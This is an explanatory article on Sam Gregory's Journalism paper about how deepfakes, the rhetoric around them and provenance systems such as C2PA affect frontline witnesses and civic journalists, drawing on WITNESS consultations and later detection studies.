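# Sam Gregory's article in Journalism on deepfakes, authenticity infrastructure and witnessing

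## The article and the consultations behind it, 2018 to 2021

"Deepfakes, misinformation and disinformation and authenticity infrastructure responses: Impacts on frontline witnessing ..." is a peer-reviewed article by Sam Gregory, a researcher and human rights practitioner. It appeared in the journal *Journalism*, online in 2021 and in print in March 2022 (volume 23, issue 3). It is about what happens to people who film abuses, or report on their own communities, once AI can produce convincing fake video. In *From Social Media to Deepfakes*, a doctoral thesis for the University of Westminster, Gregory (2024) summed up the article as a study of three pressures on such people: deepfakes as they actually exist, the rhetoric about them, and the proposed solutions. The account of the article's claims here relies on that thesis and on works that cite the article.

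During the consultations, Gregory was programme director of WITNESS, a human rights network that helps people use video and technology to document abuses. The Carnegie Council has since introduced him as the network's executive director. WITNESS began after a bystander's video of police beating an African American set off a national debate about police brutality in the United States. Its staff train activists to film material that courts can use. They also lobby technology companies, and pressed YouTube for a tool to blur faces. Gregory helped shape the kind of system that the article examines, as co-chair of the threats and harms taskforce of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led body that publishes a technical standard for recording a media file's history.

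### Witnesses and fakes

Frontline witnessing means recording abuses or events on the spot. The person filming may be living through them, like a favela resident who films a police raid, or may be there as an activist or journalist. Distant witnessing is the active work of people elsewhere who verify, curate, remix or analyse such footage, or follow it live. This work can be slow. WITNESS's *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018) mentions an image from Ghouta, Syria, that took three days to verify. In a passage of the article quoted in the thesis, Gregory wrote that these distant analysts and verifiers act with "a range of expectations, purposes, accountability, and processes". Civic journalism is reporting by citizens, community media and small local outlets rather than large news organisations. One example is Coletivo Papo Reto, an independent communications collective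 in the favelas of Rio de Janeiro.

A deepfake is video, audio or an image in which AI makes someone seem to say or do something they did not. Johnson, in *Report on a One-Day Expert Workshop on Understanding Deepfakes*, describes how harassers pasted the face of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, into a pornographic video. A shallowfake is real footage that someone has made misleading without needing AI, by relabelling it, lightly editing it or placing it in a false context. One of Johnson's examples is a video of a burning building in India that people passed off as footage from South Africa around the time of xenophobic attacks there.

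Authenticity infrastructure means the tools and standards that record where a piece of media came from and how it was changed, so that others can check. Some tools work during filming, and others log edits at publication or trace copies of a file as it spreads.

### The meetings

In his thesis, Gregory describes the article as resting on "a series of expert consultations globally", but he does not list them there. WITNESS ran a number of meetings on deepfakes between June 2018 and the end of 2020. These are probably the consultations he meant, since the dates and themes fit and he presented at or facilitated several of them.

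The first consultation took place on 11 June 2018. WITNESS and First Draft, a project of the Shorenstein Center at Harvard Kennedy School, brought together thirty technologists, machine learning specialists, academics, human rights researchers and journalists. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not say who said it. By WITNESS's account, researchers disagreed about whether forgers or detectors would win in the long run, although detection was easier at the time. Much of the discussion was about older problems, such as recycled photos. A fact-checker could often debunk one in thirty seconds with a reverse image search, but the same photo might turn up years later in another crisis. There was no good equivalent of reverse image search for video, so people had to search with still thumbnails.

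The meeting produced eight recommendations. The first was to research ways of tracking provenance (the recorded history of a media file) that many people could use and that would protect privacy, free speech and vulnerable creators. WITNESS took this up in its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*. Another was for platforms to build reverse video search. One included an acknowledgement that the meeting had lacked voices from the Global South, marginalised communities in the United States and Europe, policy and legal specialists, and artists.

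The later meetings partly filled that gap. Gregory explained the reasoning behind them in a 2019 interview for the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion*. He said that people in Silicon Valley, Washington and Brussels were debating the solutions, while vulnerable communities in the Global South had suffered most from similar misinformation, often on WhatsApp rather than on the platforms Western policymakers had in mind.

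WITNESS held its Brazilian consultations first, meeting community activists in Rio de Janeiro in the first half of 2019 and holding a larger workshop in São Paulo on 25 July. WITNESS's *Deepfakes* (2019) reports that more than 25 people attended the workshop, from organisations that included the fact-checkers Agência Lupa and Aos Fatos, the newspaper Folha, Reuters, Facebook, the digital rights group Coding Rights and Papo Reto. Participants voted with dot stickers on a fixed set of threats, collected by WITNESS at earlier workshops and pasted on the wall. They then split into four groups (community organisations, media and fact-checkers, human rights groups, technologists) to add threats of their own.

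Voting on threats, participants prioritised attacks on the credibility of journalists and activists, AI-generated sexual imagery, attacks on social movements and their leaders, and the discrediting of video as evidence in court. They also chose conspiracy campaigns, micro-targeting and floods of falsehood. They discussed solutions in three groups instead of voting, and wanted media literacy for grassroots communities, cheap and explainable detection tools, and more openness from the platforms. They had little faith in teaching the public to spot fakes by eye. Gregory told them about a researcher who had published the finding that deepfakes do not blink. Within weeks somebody sent him one that did, but people kept repeating the tip.

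On 26 November 2019 the Centre for Human Rights at the University of Pretoria co-hosted the next workshop. Thirty people came from Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Uganda, Zimbabwe, the United Kingdom and Italy. This time participants used dots in three colours to mark which of the threats identified earlier were easiest to tackle, most important, and most in need of collaboration. Johnson reports three priorities that needed the most joint work: attacks on the credibility of public figures, human rights defenders and journalists; gender-based attacks on the credibility of defenders and journalists; and "poisoning the well", which means slipping a few convincing fakes into a leak of real material. Participants judged some other threats important but more straightforward, including faked clips in anti-vaccination campaigns, newsrooms swamped with unverifiable media, and non-consensual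 pornography.

More than half the participants then chose the group on public literacy, which ranked solutions by the number of stars each received. Translating the vocabulary into local languages came first with five stars. Working through existing community leaders got four, and involving the social media platforms got three. Participants also reviewed a draft Twitter policy on manipulated media. Most preferred warning labels to removal, partly because fact-checkers find it harder to debunk content that is no longer available. They also doubted that Twitter could judge content in languages and settings it barely knew.

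The third regional workshop took place on 3 March 2020 in Petaling Jaya, Malaysia, though the cover of WITNESS's *Deepfakes* (2020) gives the place as Kuala Lumpur. The 35 participants came from Malaysia, Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar, Singapore, Thailand, India, Sri Lanka and Taiwan. Each voted with twelve red dots on threats from the earlier workshops, and could put any number of dots on a single threat. Among the broad categories, the slide towards a "zero trust" world ranked first, followed by misinformation in elections, attacks on the news process, and the targeting or misuse of deepfakes by public figures. Among specific threats, gender-based attacks ranked first, followed by cyberbullying, non-consensual sexual imagery and attacks on the credibility of social movements. Participants also worried that under-resourced courts would start to reject video evidence, and that wrongdoers would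 benefit from what scholars call the liar's dividend, the chance to dismiss real footage as fake.

Participants in the Malaysian workshop also voted on two alternative statements about authenticity infrastructure. The first was that viewers need to know who made and changed a piece of media before they can trust it. The second was that requiring authors to be identified excludes people who work in dangerous places, such as those who report on war or human rights violations. Everyone chose the second, though one participant thought that protections such as encryption could ease the problem.

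Later in 2020 WITNESS and MediaJustice, a group with a national network of grassroots organisers, ran a workshop for activists and researchers in the United States. It included some of the American communities that had been missing from the 2018 meeting. WITNESS (2020) gives no head count or ranking of threats, so the workshop adds less evidence than the other events. The discussion was largely about the "emotional core" of misinformation, the real grievance that makes people want to believe a false story. Participants also practised reverse image and video search, which many had never used, on real social media posts.

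### Where the fears departed from the American debate

According to Johnson, people debating deepfakes in the United States tended to picture a foreign power faking a statement by a senior official. Grassroots representatives in Pretoria feared agents of their own state. They imagined police manipulating a video to justify an operation, or someone framing activists to turn opposition groups against them. The community group in São Paulo warned that local leaders could be imprisoned on fabricated evidence. Participants in Malaysia pointed to West Papua, where they said the state spread inaccurate news while prosecuting journalists, and those from southern Thailand worried about forged confessions. Many participants expected little help from legislation because governments had already used "fake news" laws against critics.

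The second departure concerned violence. Participants in Pretoria thought a deepfake might get people killed, rather than only mislead them. Shallowfakes had already contributed to deaths in India, where someone cut the closing message from an educational video about child abduction. The remaining footage fed rumours of real kidnappings, and mobs lynched innocent people. The Malaysian workshop feared deepfakes of known people calling for attacks, which could plausibly do more harm than such a crude edit. These fears were forecasts, since none of the workshops had a case at the time of a deepfake that had set off a killing, and WITNESS told participants that deepfakes were not yet widespread.

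Deepfakes were already harming women. Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, estimated in 2019 that 96% of those online were pornographic and targeted women, and the organisers presented this figure in Pretoria and Malaysia. For activists, sexual deepfakes were also a political threat, because a fake sex video can drive a journalist or an organiser out of public life. Movement leaders faced a further risk that had little to do with elections or national politics. Lana Souza, a co-founder of Papo Reto, told the São Paulo workshop that favela residents cared little about how the technology worked but worried about their reputations and getting home alive, since a false video could set drug dealers or the police against them.

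Perhaps the most practical disagreement was over where to spend money. Researchers and companies were investing in deepfake detection. Journalists in São Paulo replied that they still could not check whether a video on WhatsApp was an old clip with a new caption, and that without tools for this everyday problem "deepfakes detection is a luxury". Participants at the 2018 meeting had already asked for reverse video search. In Pretoria, participants wanted image search built into WhatsApp because fact-checkers cannot see what circulates in private groups. They also doubted that the advanced forensic methods they had just seen demonstrated would reach grassroots groups, or even newsrooms, for a long time. The argument for these priorities is hard to fault in 2019, when shallowfakes vastly outnumbered deepfakes, but it would weaken if cheaper synthesis made deepfakes more common.

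A minority of participants questioned how serious a threat deepfakes were. A few people in Pretoria did not think they were an urgent matter in sub-Saharan Africa, and the literacy group there observed that the public might see them as a Western problem because local examples were lacking. In Malaysia, one participant thought deepfakes were no worse than existing manipulated media.

### What one-day workshops can establish

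WITNESS's *Workshop report from 1st regional meeting* (2020) notes "significant consistency" in the threats and solutions that emerged across its meetings in the Global South. Some of that consistency comes from the method, because participants at each workshop voted on threats collected at earlier ones. The organisers also gave presentations before the voting. In Pretoria and Malaysia these included a session on deepfakes and gender-based violence, which may have raised gender-based attacks in the ranking, although the Deeptrace estimate gives independent reason to put them near the top. Participants also raised new ideas in the group exercises. Those in São Paulo brought up the reuse of archive footage to implicate protesters, and those in Malaysia brought up live face swaps that could present a journalist with a source who does not exist.

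The numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. In Pretoria, only one sticker separated five stars from four. In Malaysia, one person could put all twelve dots on one threat, so the totals don't distinguish many worried people from a few very worried ones. The 35 participants there came from nine countries, an average of about four per country. WITNESS also suggested that the spread of COVID-19 at the time, early March 2020, had raised concern about health misinformation.

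The organisers invited these people because they already worked on disinformation, human rights or technology. This was a sensible way to discover what can go wrong, since a fact-checker or a favela organiser will know of dangers that a random sample of the public would miss. But it cannot show how common the worries are, even among journalists and activists in the same countries. WITNESS also sought out people who had experienced or countered similar harms, and who might take the threat more seriously than their colleagues.

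WITNESS chose the guests for the consultations, framed the threats, chaired the discussion and published most of the results. Johnson's report calls the consultations one strand of the organisation's advocacy. According to the World Economic Forum, Gregory began the "Prepare, Don't Panic" effort on deepfakes in 2018, the year of the first meeting, and WITNESS's *Prepare, Don't Panic* page lists the workshop reports beside an opinion piece that draws on the same consultations. Gregory helped to write the São Paulo report, and in the thesis he acknowledges that working for a human rights organisation shapes his research. This does not make the findings false, and a campaign that tells people not to panic has some reason to avoid exaggeration. But researchers would have to ask people whom WITNESS did not invite to find out how many journalists in Nairobi or Jakarta share the fears recorded at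 these workshops.

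## The article's claims about deepfakes and their effect on witnesses

People at the workshops feared that somebody might make a fake, such as a sex video of a movement leader. They also feared that officials might dismiss genuine footage because fakes exist. These fears match two of the pressures in Gregory's article, the reality of deepfakes and the rhetoric about them. The rhetoric can do damage even in a country where hardly anyone has made a deepfake, since a minister can still call a real video one.

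### How the liar's dividend works

In 2019, the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described the liar's dividend, which is the ability of liars to dismiss real footage as fake because people know that such fakes exist. Suppose someone films soldiers beating a detainee, and the army replies, without evidence, that AI made the video. The denial sounds possible, so the person who filmed must now show that the footage is real. This is harder than exposing a forgery, because one flaw can give a fake away but no single test rules out every kind of manipulation. Checking the footage may take days, far longer than issuing the denial, and public attention may have moved on by then.

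An army can gain from falsely calling a recording a deepfake even if few people believe it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on evidence at the International Criminal Court, argues that such a claim can delay a case, force costly disputes between experts and reduce the weight of the recording without persuading the judges.

A large broadcaster can usually answer such a denial because it has a reputation, keeps its original files and employs people who can explain how it got the pictures. A favela resident with a phone may have only a copy compressed by WhatsApp, and may need to stay anonymous and so be unable to vouch for the clip in public. In his thesis, Gregory describes civic journalists working in a climate of "radical doubt and distrust" that predated deepfakes. In a February 2021 WIRED opinion piece, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Deepfake Danger Is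 Less About the Videos Themselves*, he reported that journalists and human rights defenders feared having to "relentlessly prove what's real and what is fake".

### Unequal access to detection and the Myanmar video

According to the thesis, the article also identifies gaps in access to detection tools as a problem for human rights defenders. A 2021 case from Myanmar shows that having a detection tool is not enough.

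In March of that year, a video appeared of a detained chief minister giving a detailed account of providing gold. The military government, which had seized power in a coup, later drew on his statements to bring corruption charges against Aung San Suu Kyi. The minister's face and voice seemed distorted, and many people in Myanmar suspected a deepfake. Some ran the clip through public detection tools, as Coconuts' *Is this guy for real?* describes. In a second WIRED piece, *The World Needs Deepfake Experts to Stem This Chaos*, Gregory discussed online detectors that had put the chance of a deepfake above 90%.

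Gregory thought the detectors were wrong. He told Coconuts that compression had probably caused the visual flaws and that the video was more likely a forced confession. WITNESS (2021) published his shorter verdict on its blog, that it "probably wasn't a deepfake". His expert judgement was not proof, but it explained the evidence better than a percentage from a website, and most people who saw the percentage had no specialist to ask.

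The case also differs from the usual account of the liar's dividend, because the mistaken claim came from people who opposed the government. MediaCommons' *Deepfakes claims, deepfake detection and the forensic mindset*, an essay that cites Gregory's article, argues that people without power also claim that footage is deepfaked, while activists and journalists in places like Myanmar and Georgia lack the means to test such claims. The mistake could also have hurt the opposition. If the politician spoke under duress, his confession was worthless even if the video was genuine, and the argument over whether it was faked drew attention away from that.

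### Satire and remix

Gregory predicts that platforms will have particular trouble with satire and remix. An activist who fakes a video of a general singing and a propagandist who fakes one of him confessing to a crime may use the same software. Detection tools can at best identify both videos as altered by AI, and can't determine whether the audience will recognize the satire. Platforms rely on automated tools because they handle too much material for people to judge every clip. If they remove too much, they silence a long-established form of protest, but if they remove too little, people who want to deceive can claim they were joking.

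Events in Sudan support this. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) describes a recording from March 2024 in which the paramilitary leader known as Hemedti seemed to plot with civilian politicians. It was one of several that members of the public made as sarcasm or to raise awareness. Although it had been declared AI-generated, people later shared it as authentic, and national television helped to spread it.

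During Hungary's 2026 election campaign, a TikTok page called its content satirical parody while posting videos about forced conscription in Ukraine. WITNESS (2026) described the page in a submission to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The submission also describes a video from the Fidesz party's official account that shows a girl mourning a father sent to fight in Ukraine. In the caption, the party conceded that the video might be AI but added that war was truly horrific. Requiring labels would have done little here, because the party had more or less labelled the video itself.

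### Does a false denial work?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, none of them still active, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed the story was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

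Two of the experiments compared text with video. After a text report, the false claims raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations, a small to medium effect in this field. In the February 2021 experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. The claims mostly failed against video, except in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in the earlier experiment, but the later one also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high. Schiff and colleagues could not say which change mattered.

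A smaller experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in a German sample real footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, and told them the speaker was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. The lie also made people more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

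This result is less alarming than it looks. The study compared lying with apologising, which admits the offence, so it shows that lying works better than confessing but not whether it works better than silence. Belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the lie's advantage (0.20 of 1.22 points). Most participants were students, and few would have known the politicians. Still, Grohmann and colleagues fairly object that half of the videos in the American study were already somewhat familiar to viewers, which may have made them harder to deny. Both teams collected their data before the video generators of 2025 appeared, so neither study can show how much protection video gives a witness now.

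Neither team tested the situation that most concerns Gregory. The speakers in these experiments were politicians defending their own reputations, and Schiff and colleagues cropped news banners out of the videos so that the source would not influence the answers. An experiment on Gregory's claim would vary whether a broadcaster or a stranger filmed a beating, and then have the police deny it.

Outside the laboratory, claiming that a recording is fake can fail badly. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, although the evidence indicated that it was authentic. Mohamed analysed 105 of the most-liked comments on his post and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of him and 1.9% expressed belief. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet produce the inside jokes and overlapping voices on the recording, an argument that is weaker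 now that AI has improved. Others simply thought he was lying. Mohamed also looked at 106 comments on a real deepfake, a recording in which Sudan's army chief seemed to order an attack on civilians. Of these, 82.1% expressed distrust, but mostly of the man who had posted it or of his story, and suspicion of AI made up only 10.3% of the themes. Popular comments on two posts are weak evidence, but they suggest that people judge a recording largely by whom they already trust. A sympathetic audience would then believe a witness more readily than an audience that dislikes the witness's group.

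### Cases from the Rapid Response Force

In March 2023 WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious files from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups to forensic specialists. WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* presents it as a response to three problems: frontline groups lacked access to experts, the available tools were unreliable, and their results were hard to interpret. A regional version followed in Brazil, set up for the October 2026 election according to WITNESS's *Reality Check*.

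According to WITNESS, about a third of the cases that reach the Force involve authentic media that somebody has wrongly called AI. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate claimed that a genuine recording of his own campaign speech was doctored. Social media users dismissed a real video of Benjamin Netanyahu in a coffee shop as a deepfake. The figure of a third covers both cynical denials and honest confusion, and it comes only from files that someone doubted enough to send in. It is therefore weak evidence of how often people dismiss real footage in general, but it does show that false suspicion takes up much of the specialists' time.

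The caseload only partly matches the threats that participants ranked highest in the 2018 to 2020 workshops. Sexual deepfakes of women in public life remain common, and WITNESS cites an estimate that one in six US congresswomen has been a target. None of the top-ranked threats was specific to audio, yet Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, call audio the most prevalent type of AI manipulation and the hardest to check. Supposedly leaked phone calls turned up around elections in Bolivia and Iraq. One recording seemed to feature the former Bolivian president Evo Morales, and a native Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm that it was authentic by studying its rhythm and grammar.

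Workshop participants had also worried about fabricated evidence against activists. In Georgia, a video was used in legal proceedings against protesters, and a detection tool flagged it as AI-generated. The specialists found that the tool had reacted to blurring and a red circle, both ordinary edits. As in Myanmar, anyone who relied on the tool alone would have wrongly accused the authorities of using an AI-generated video.

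### Detectors on footage from poorer countries

Even specialists using some of the most advanced tools got no reliable result in 36% of the cases analysed, which WITNESS attributes to factors such as heavy compression and unrepresentative training data. Examples in *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak), a proposed framework for judging detectors, include a video said to show the Philippine president taking cocaine, too poor in quality to analyse, and a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war, whose frequencies differed from those in the training data. Detectors have also performed poorly on Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic. Many look for faces, so they are of little use on footage of an explosion or a fire.

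Some of this weakness is common to deepfake detectors in general. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, tested detectors on more than 500,000 deepfake images. Fewer than half scored above 60% on AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine files; 50% is no better than chance. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) reports that detectors also struggled with political deepfakes that had circulated in the real world, and did worse on video than on images.

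Detectors are also less accurate in some languages. An audio detector in *AUDDT* (2025) was more than 90% accurate on widely used test sets but only 26% accurate on a Japanese one. Japan is rich, so the gap seems to depend more on training data than on national wealth. Detectors trained mostly on English also did poorly on South-East Asian languages in *Bridging the SEA Gap* (2026), though further training on those languages helped. A lip-sync detector called *LADDER* (2026) wrongly flagged 34.8% to 77.6% of genuine videos as fake, depending on the language, unless users first recalibrated it on real local videos.

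Differences between groups of people are smaller in at least one test. *BabelFake* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that most gaps by sex or ethnicity were under 4 AUC points, and the largest was 6.4 (81.1 for white subjects and 74.7 for others). Poor sound, compression and unfamiliar languages probably harm detection more than the speaker's ethnicity itself.

These tests do not give a single accuracy figure for footage from poorer countries. In *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025), Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, including Gregory, released a collection that could help to produce such a figure. It combines more than 50,000 synthetic files with real cases from the Force, sorted into likely manipulated, likely authentic and inconclusive.

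False alarms, in which a detector labels genuine video as fake, matter most for Gregory's argument. A detector that mislabels three-quarters of the genuine videos in some language gives accused officials a technical-looking excuse to dismiss real footage. In WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, he warns that faulty detection "makes it easy to deny the real". Better access to an unreliable detector could therefore leave witnesses worse off.

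### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that fear of deepfakes exceeds their measured effect. Some researchers doubt that a deepfake persuades people any better than the same falsehood in writing, and others point out that fake news makes up a small part of what most people read and watch. After the 2024 elections, many commentators concluded that AI had not changed the results. Mohamed found that AI-generated disinformation in Sudan was still limited, and that most falsehoods were text or real footage taken out of context.

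Experiments suggest that deepfakes can do harm even when viewers doubt them. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, gave 802 participants the same false message about a politician as a deepfake, a crudely edited video or a real video in a false context. People found the deepfake and the crude edit hard to believe, but both left them with a false impression. This supports the sceptics' point that old-fashioned editing can mislead too, but it also means that studies of whether people believe a fake will understate the harm. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes research in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

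Gregory shares much of the sceptics' view. In his thesis he calls deepfakes a "hyperbolised" phenomenon and sets them beside older methods of attacking journalists and activists, and he urges roughly the same restraint with his slogan, "Prepare, don't panic". But in 2024 he wrote that generative AI tools had probably increased the risk to vulnerable groups and made plausible denial easier. The following year Wojciak and anlen reported a sharp rise in suspected AI videos after Google released Veo 3 and OpenAI released Sora 2. In *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*, Gregory's colleague anlen (2025) responded to the post-election relief by arguing that journalists and human rights defenders had faced serious threats throughout, whoever won.

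Video is still powerful evidence, though. In Minneapolis in early 2026, bystanders filmed violence by federal immigration agents, and WITNESS's *It's getting harder but not impossible to film, verify and preserve* (2026) credits their footage with contradicting official statements and forcing a political response. Conditions there were close to the best a witness can have, because several people were filming in an American city under national press attention. Someone alone with a phone in a village in Darfur has far less to counter a denial with, and surveys of how viewers rate politicians do not measure how hard it is for that person to be believed.

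## The article's claims about systems that prove media authentic

Authenticity infrastructure lets a witness attach evidence of origin to genuine footage at the moment of filming, as an alternative to detecting fakes. It is the main "proposed solution" whose side effects worried Gregory. He was concerned that a tool for proving footage real could hurt the people who most need to be believed.

### How a provenance record works

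The most prominent version is the C2PA standard, which the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025) analyzes in detail. When a camera or app that supports the standard captures footage, it saves the footage with metadata such as the time, the GPS position and the make of the device. The software turns these details into statements called assertions. It also computes a hash of the footage, a short string of characters calculated from the file that changes if even a single pixel does.

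Next, the software bundles the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. The signer is usually a camera maker, an app provider or a publisher, rather than the person filming. An organisation called a certificate authority vouches for the signer by issuing a certificate that ties the key to its owner. The signed package, called a manifest, is stored inside the file or in a separate database.

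If someone later crops the footage in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds an assertion about the crop and signs a new claim, so the history grows with each edit. A viewer's software can then recompute the hash to see whether the file has changed since the last signature, verify the signature, and check whether the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted authorities. It grades the manifest as well-formed, valid or trusted. The highest grade, trusted, requires a certificate from a listed authority.

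Suppose a bystander uses an old phone to film police beating a man. The phone's ordinary camera doesn't sign footage, so the clip starts without a signed record. An app such as ProofMode, an open-source tool that WITNESS helped to develop, can sign footage even without an internet connection, but only someone who expected to need it would have it installed.

Suppose the bystander records the clip with a tool that supports C2PA, then blurs the faces of the victim and the onlookers. Blurring changes the file, so the hash no longer matches, and the chain of records breaks unless the blurring tool also supports C2PA. The bystander then sends the clip to a journalist through a messaging app. Many platforms and sharing systems strip metadata from files, and the manifest can disappear with it, leaving the journalist with a blurred video and no record to check.

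If a manifest is stripped from footage, C2PA's design lets software find a copy in an outside database by using a watermark in the footage or a fingerprint computed from it. But few such databases existed in 2025, according to the World Privacy Forum, and repeated compression can interfere with fingerprint matching.

### What a valid record shows

A valid record shows that its information belongs to this file and that nobody has tampered with it since a known signer vouched for it. C2PA states in its own guidance on harms that this does not show the content is true. If the bystander's clip had kept its manifest, a viewer could have learned which app signed it and the time and place the phone reported. The viewer still could not have known what happened before the filming started, or whether the caption named the right city.

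A shallowfake can carry a valid signature. The World Privacy Forum describes a media company that announced a video as verified, using a process that included C2PA credentials. The company later had to issue a correction because a social media user had edited older, unrelated footage into the video.

The absence of a provenance record proves even less than its presence, because a forged video may lack one, but so may genuine media from a phone too old to add a digital signature.

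### Forced inclusion, the ratchet effect and co-option

According to the thesis, the article identifies forced inclusion and the ratchet effect as problems for human rights defenders. Forced inclusion is pressure on people to use an authenticity system that they have good reason to avoid. The ratchet effect is one way this pressure can build. An optional proof becomes so common that people expect it, and then doubt any footage without it. The bystander could feel this pressure without being ordered to use a signing app, if editors and judges asked why the clip had no credentials when the police's own video of the beating did.

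Gregory also worries about who will control these systems. He warns that authenticity tools could be "co-opted within platforms as well as political regimes", and the regimes he means are those that suppress free expression in the name of fighting "fake news". He calls for qualitative and quantitative research on how to design the systems around known harms and on how audiences receive claims of authenticity.

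Gregory had worked out much of this in WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), which he wrote with Gabi Ivens and which draws on 21 interviews with tool developers, academics and practitioners. At the time, the main products were small apps that signed footage at capture. One company, Amber, worked mainly with American law enforcement to build its technology into body cameras. Ivens and Gregory pointed out that police officers would then be able to authenticate their footage in a way that protesters could not.

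Ivens and Gregory also saw that the tools could expose people. A signature that helps a court trace a video to its source can also help a corrupt officer find that source. Yemeni human rights advocates who used Tella, a documentation app, feared this so much that they turned off its metadata. Ivens and Gregory also imagined that a government could co-opt the tools by demanding authenticated media, much as Tanzania's 2018 rules required bloggers with large followings to register and pay roughly two million shillings.

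The same report gives good reasons to want the technology. People on Twitter accused Muhammad Najem, a fifteen-year-old in Syria, of lying about where he was. He recorded an appeal with Truepic, a commercial signing app, and networks such as Al Jazeera trusted the video and broadcast it. In 2018 a military tribunal in the Democratic Republic of the Congo convicted two commanders of crimes against humanity, in a case where lawyers used a signing app to strengthen their video evidence. For witnesses like these, proof is worth some trouble and even some risk. Gregory objects to what happens to everyone else once such proof becomes normal.

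In a post that WITNESS (2020) published that May, he put more weight on the reasons for refusing. He wrote that people in Rio who filmed police violence had lost their homes because of harassment after their identities became known. He argued that any system should assume good faith when someone does not sign, or does not record an edit such as a blurred face. He also wrote that engineering choices would exclude other people by accident. His example was Pokémon Go, a phone game that stopped working on phones with modified operating systems. The change was meant to protect the game's integrity, but it shut out players in countries like Myanmar who used such phones out of necessity.

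### The standard-makers' reply

C2PA concedes most of these points in its harms assessment. The assessment lists "forced association", where creators must use the system to sell their work or rank well on social media, and "implied falsehood", where people might assume that any media without credentials is false. This agreement is less independent than it looks, because Gregory co-chaired the taskforce responsible for the assessment. In a December 2021 post, Gregory and a co-author described how the taskforce collected feedback from people in civic media, activism and digital rights in different parts of the world.

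The coalition's main defence is that nobody has to take part. C2PA (2024) repeatedly responds to possible harms by saying that the specifications are "open, global and opt in", and it does not expect the big social media services to require credentials. This only partly meets the objection, because an editor, a court or a government can still require them. Against such pressure, C2PA mostly offers guidance for software makers, which it has no power to enforce, and an intention to lobby for better laws. WITNESS's *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025) recommends such "non-normative" documents as one way to protect human rights, but a product can ignore non-normative guidance and still meet the standard.

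The reply is more concrete on privacy. Redaction lets software remove some assertions, so the bystander could delete the GPS position and keep the rest of the record. But the manifest still shows that a redaction took place and usually what kind of information is missing, and nobody can redact the list of edits. C2PA also admits that if a database holds an earlier manifest, a search may turn up the details that the bystander deleted. In January 2024, version 2.0 of the standard dropped assertions about identified people, but a month later a separate group formed to write specifications for attaching verified identities. Many photographers want this because they want credit for their work. A government that wanted to require real names would also have a method already available.

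Small outlets that cannot afford a certificate may sign with one they make themselves. C2PA warns that viewers may find these signatures less credible because no independent body has verified the signer. The World Privacy Forum gives a stronger warning. C2PA's design guidance tells software to display a step by an untrusted signer as "invalid". An electoral researcher who described using the system on an observation mission thought that warnings about unlisted certificates would confuse people and breed distrust. Signing a genuine clip with a self-made certificate might therefore damage trust in it more than leaving it unsigned.

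Engineers are still working on better protection. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explores methods that range from pseudonyms to full anonymity. In one scenario, a photographer of human rights abuses wants to show an affiliation with an agency such as Reuters. The agency does not want to be able to tell which of its photographers took the picture, because a government could then force it to reveal the name. This would help people affiliated with an agency, but our bystander doesn't have one.

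### Unequal access and the missing ratchet

Gregory's worry about unequal access has largely come true. The World Privacy Forum reports that one camera maker planned to offer signing only to selected media outlets, under a separate licence. Google has built C2PA into the Pixel 10 Pro's camera, but this doesn't help people with old phones. The harms assessment also predicted that niche and open-source tools would struggle to get onto C2PA's list of trusted signers. C2PA opened a conformance programme in June 2025 to certify products and authorities, but a month later it had published very little about the tests or who ran them. At least one public-interest project, ProofMode, now has a checking tool that counts as conforming.

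The ratchet effect is harder to find. Platforms have begun to read credentials, mostly to label AI-made content. One early adopter also uses them to enforce its advertising policies, and displays a file's credentials only if the signer's authority is on the trust list. Companies therefore already decide whose records count, which is a mild form of the co-option that Gregory described. None of these uses obliges anyone to sign real footage before posting it. In March 2025, WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* still treated the split between media with and without provenance as a future problem, and urged people not to automatically dismiss media without it.

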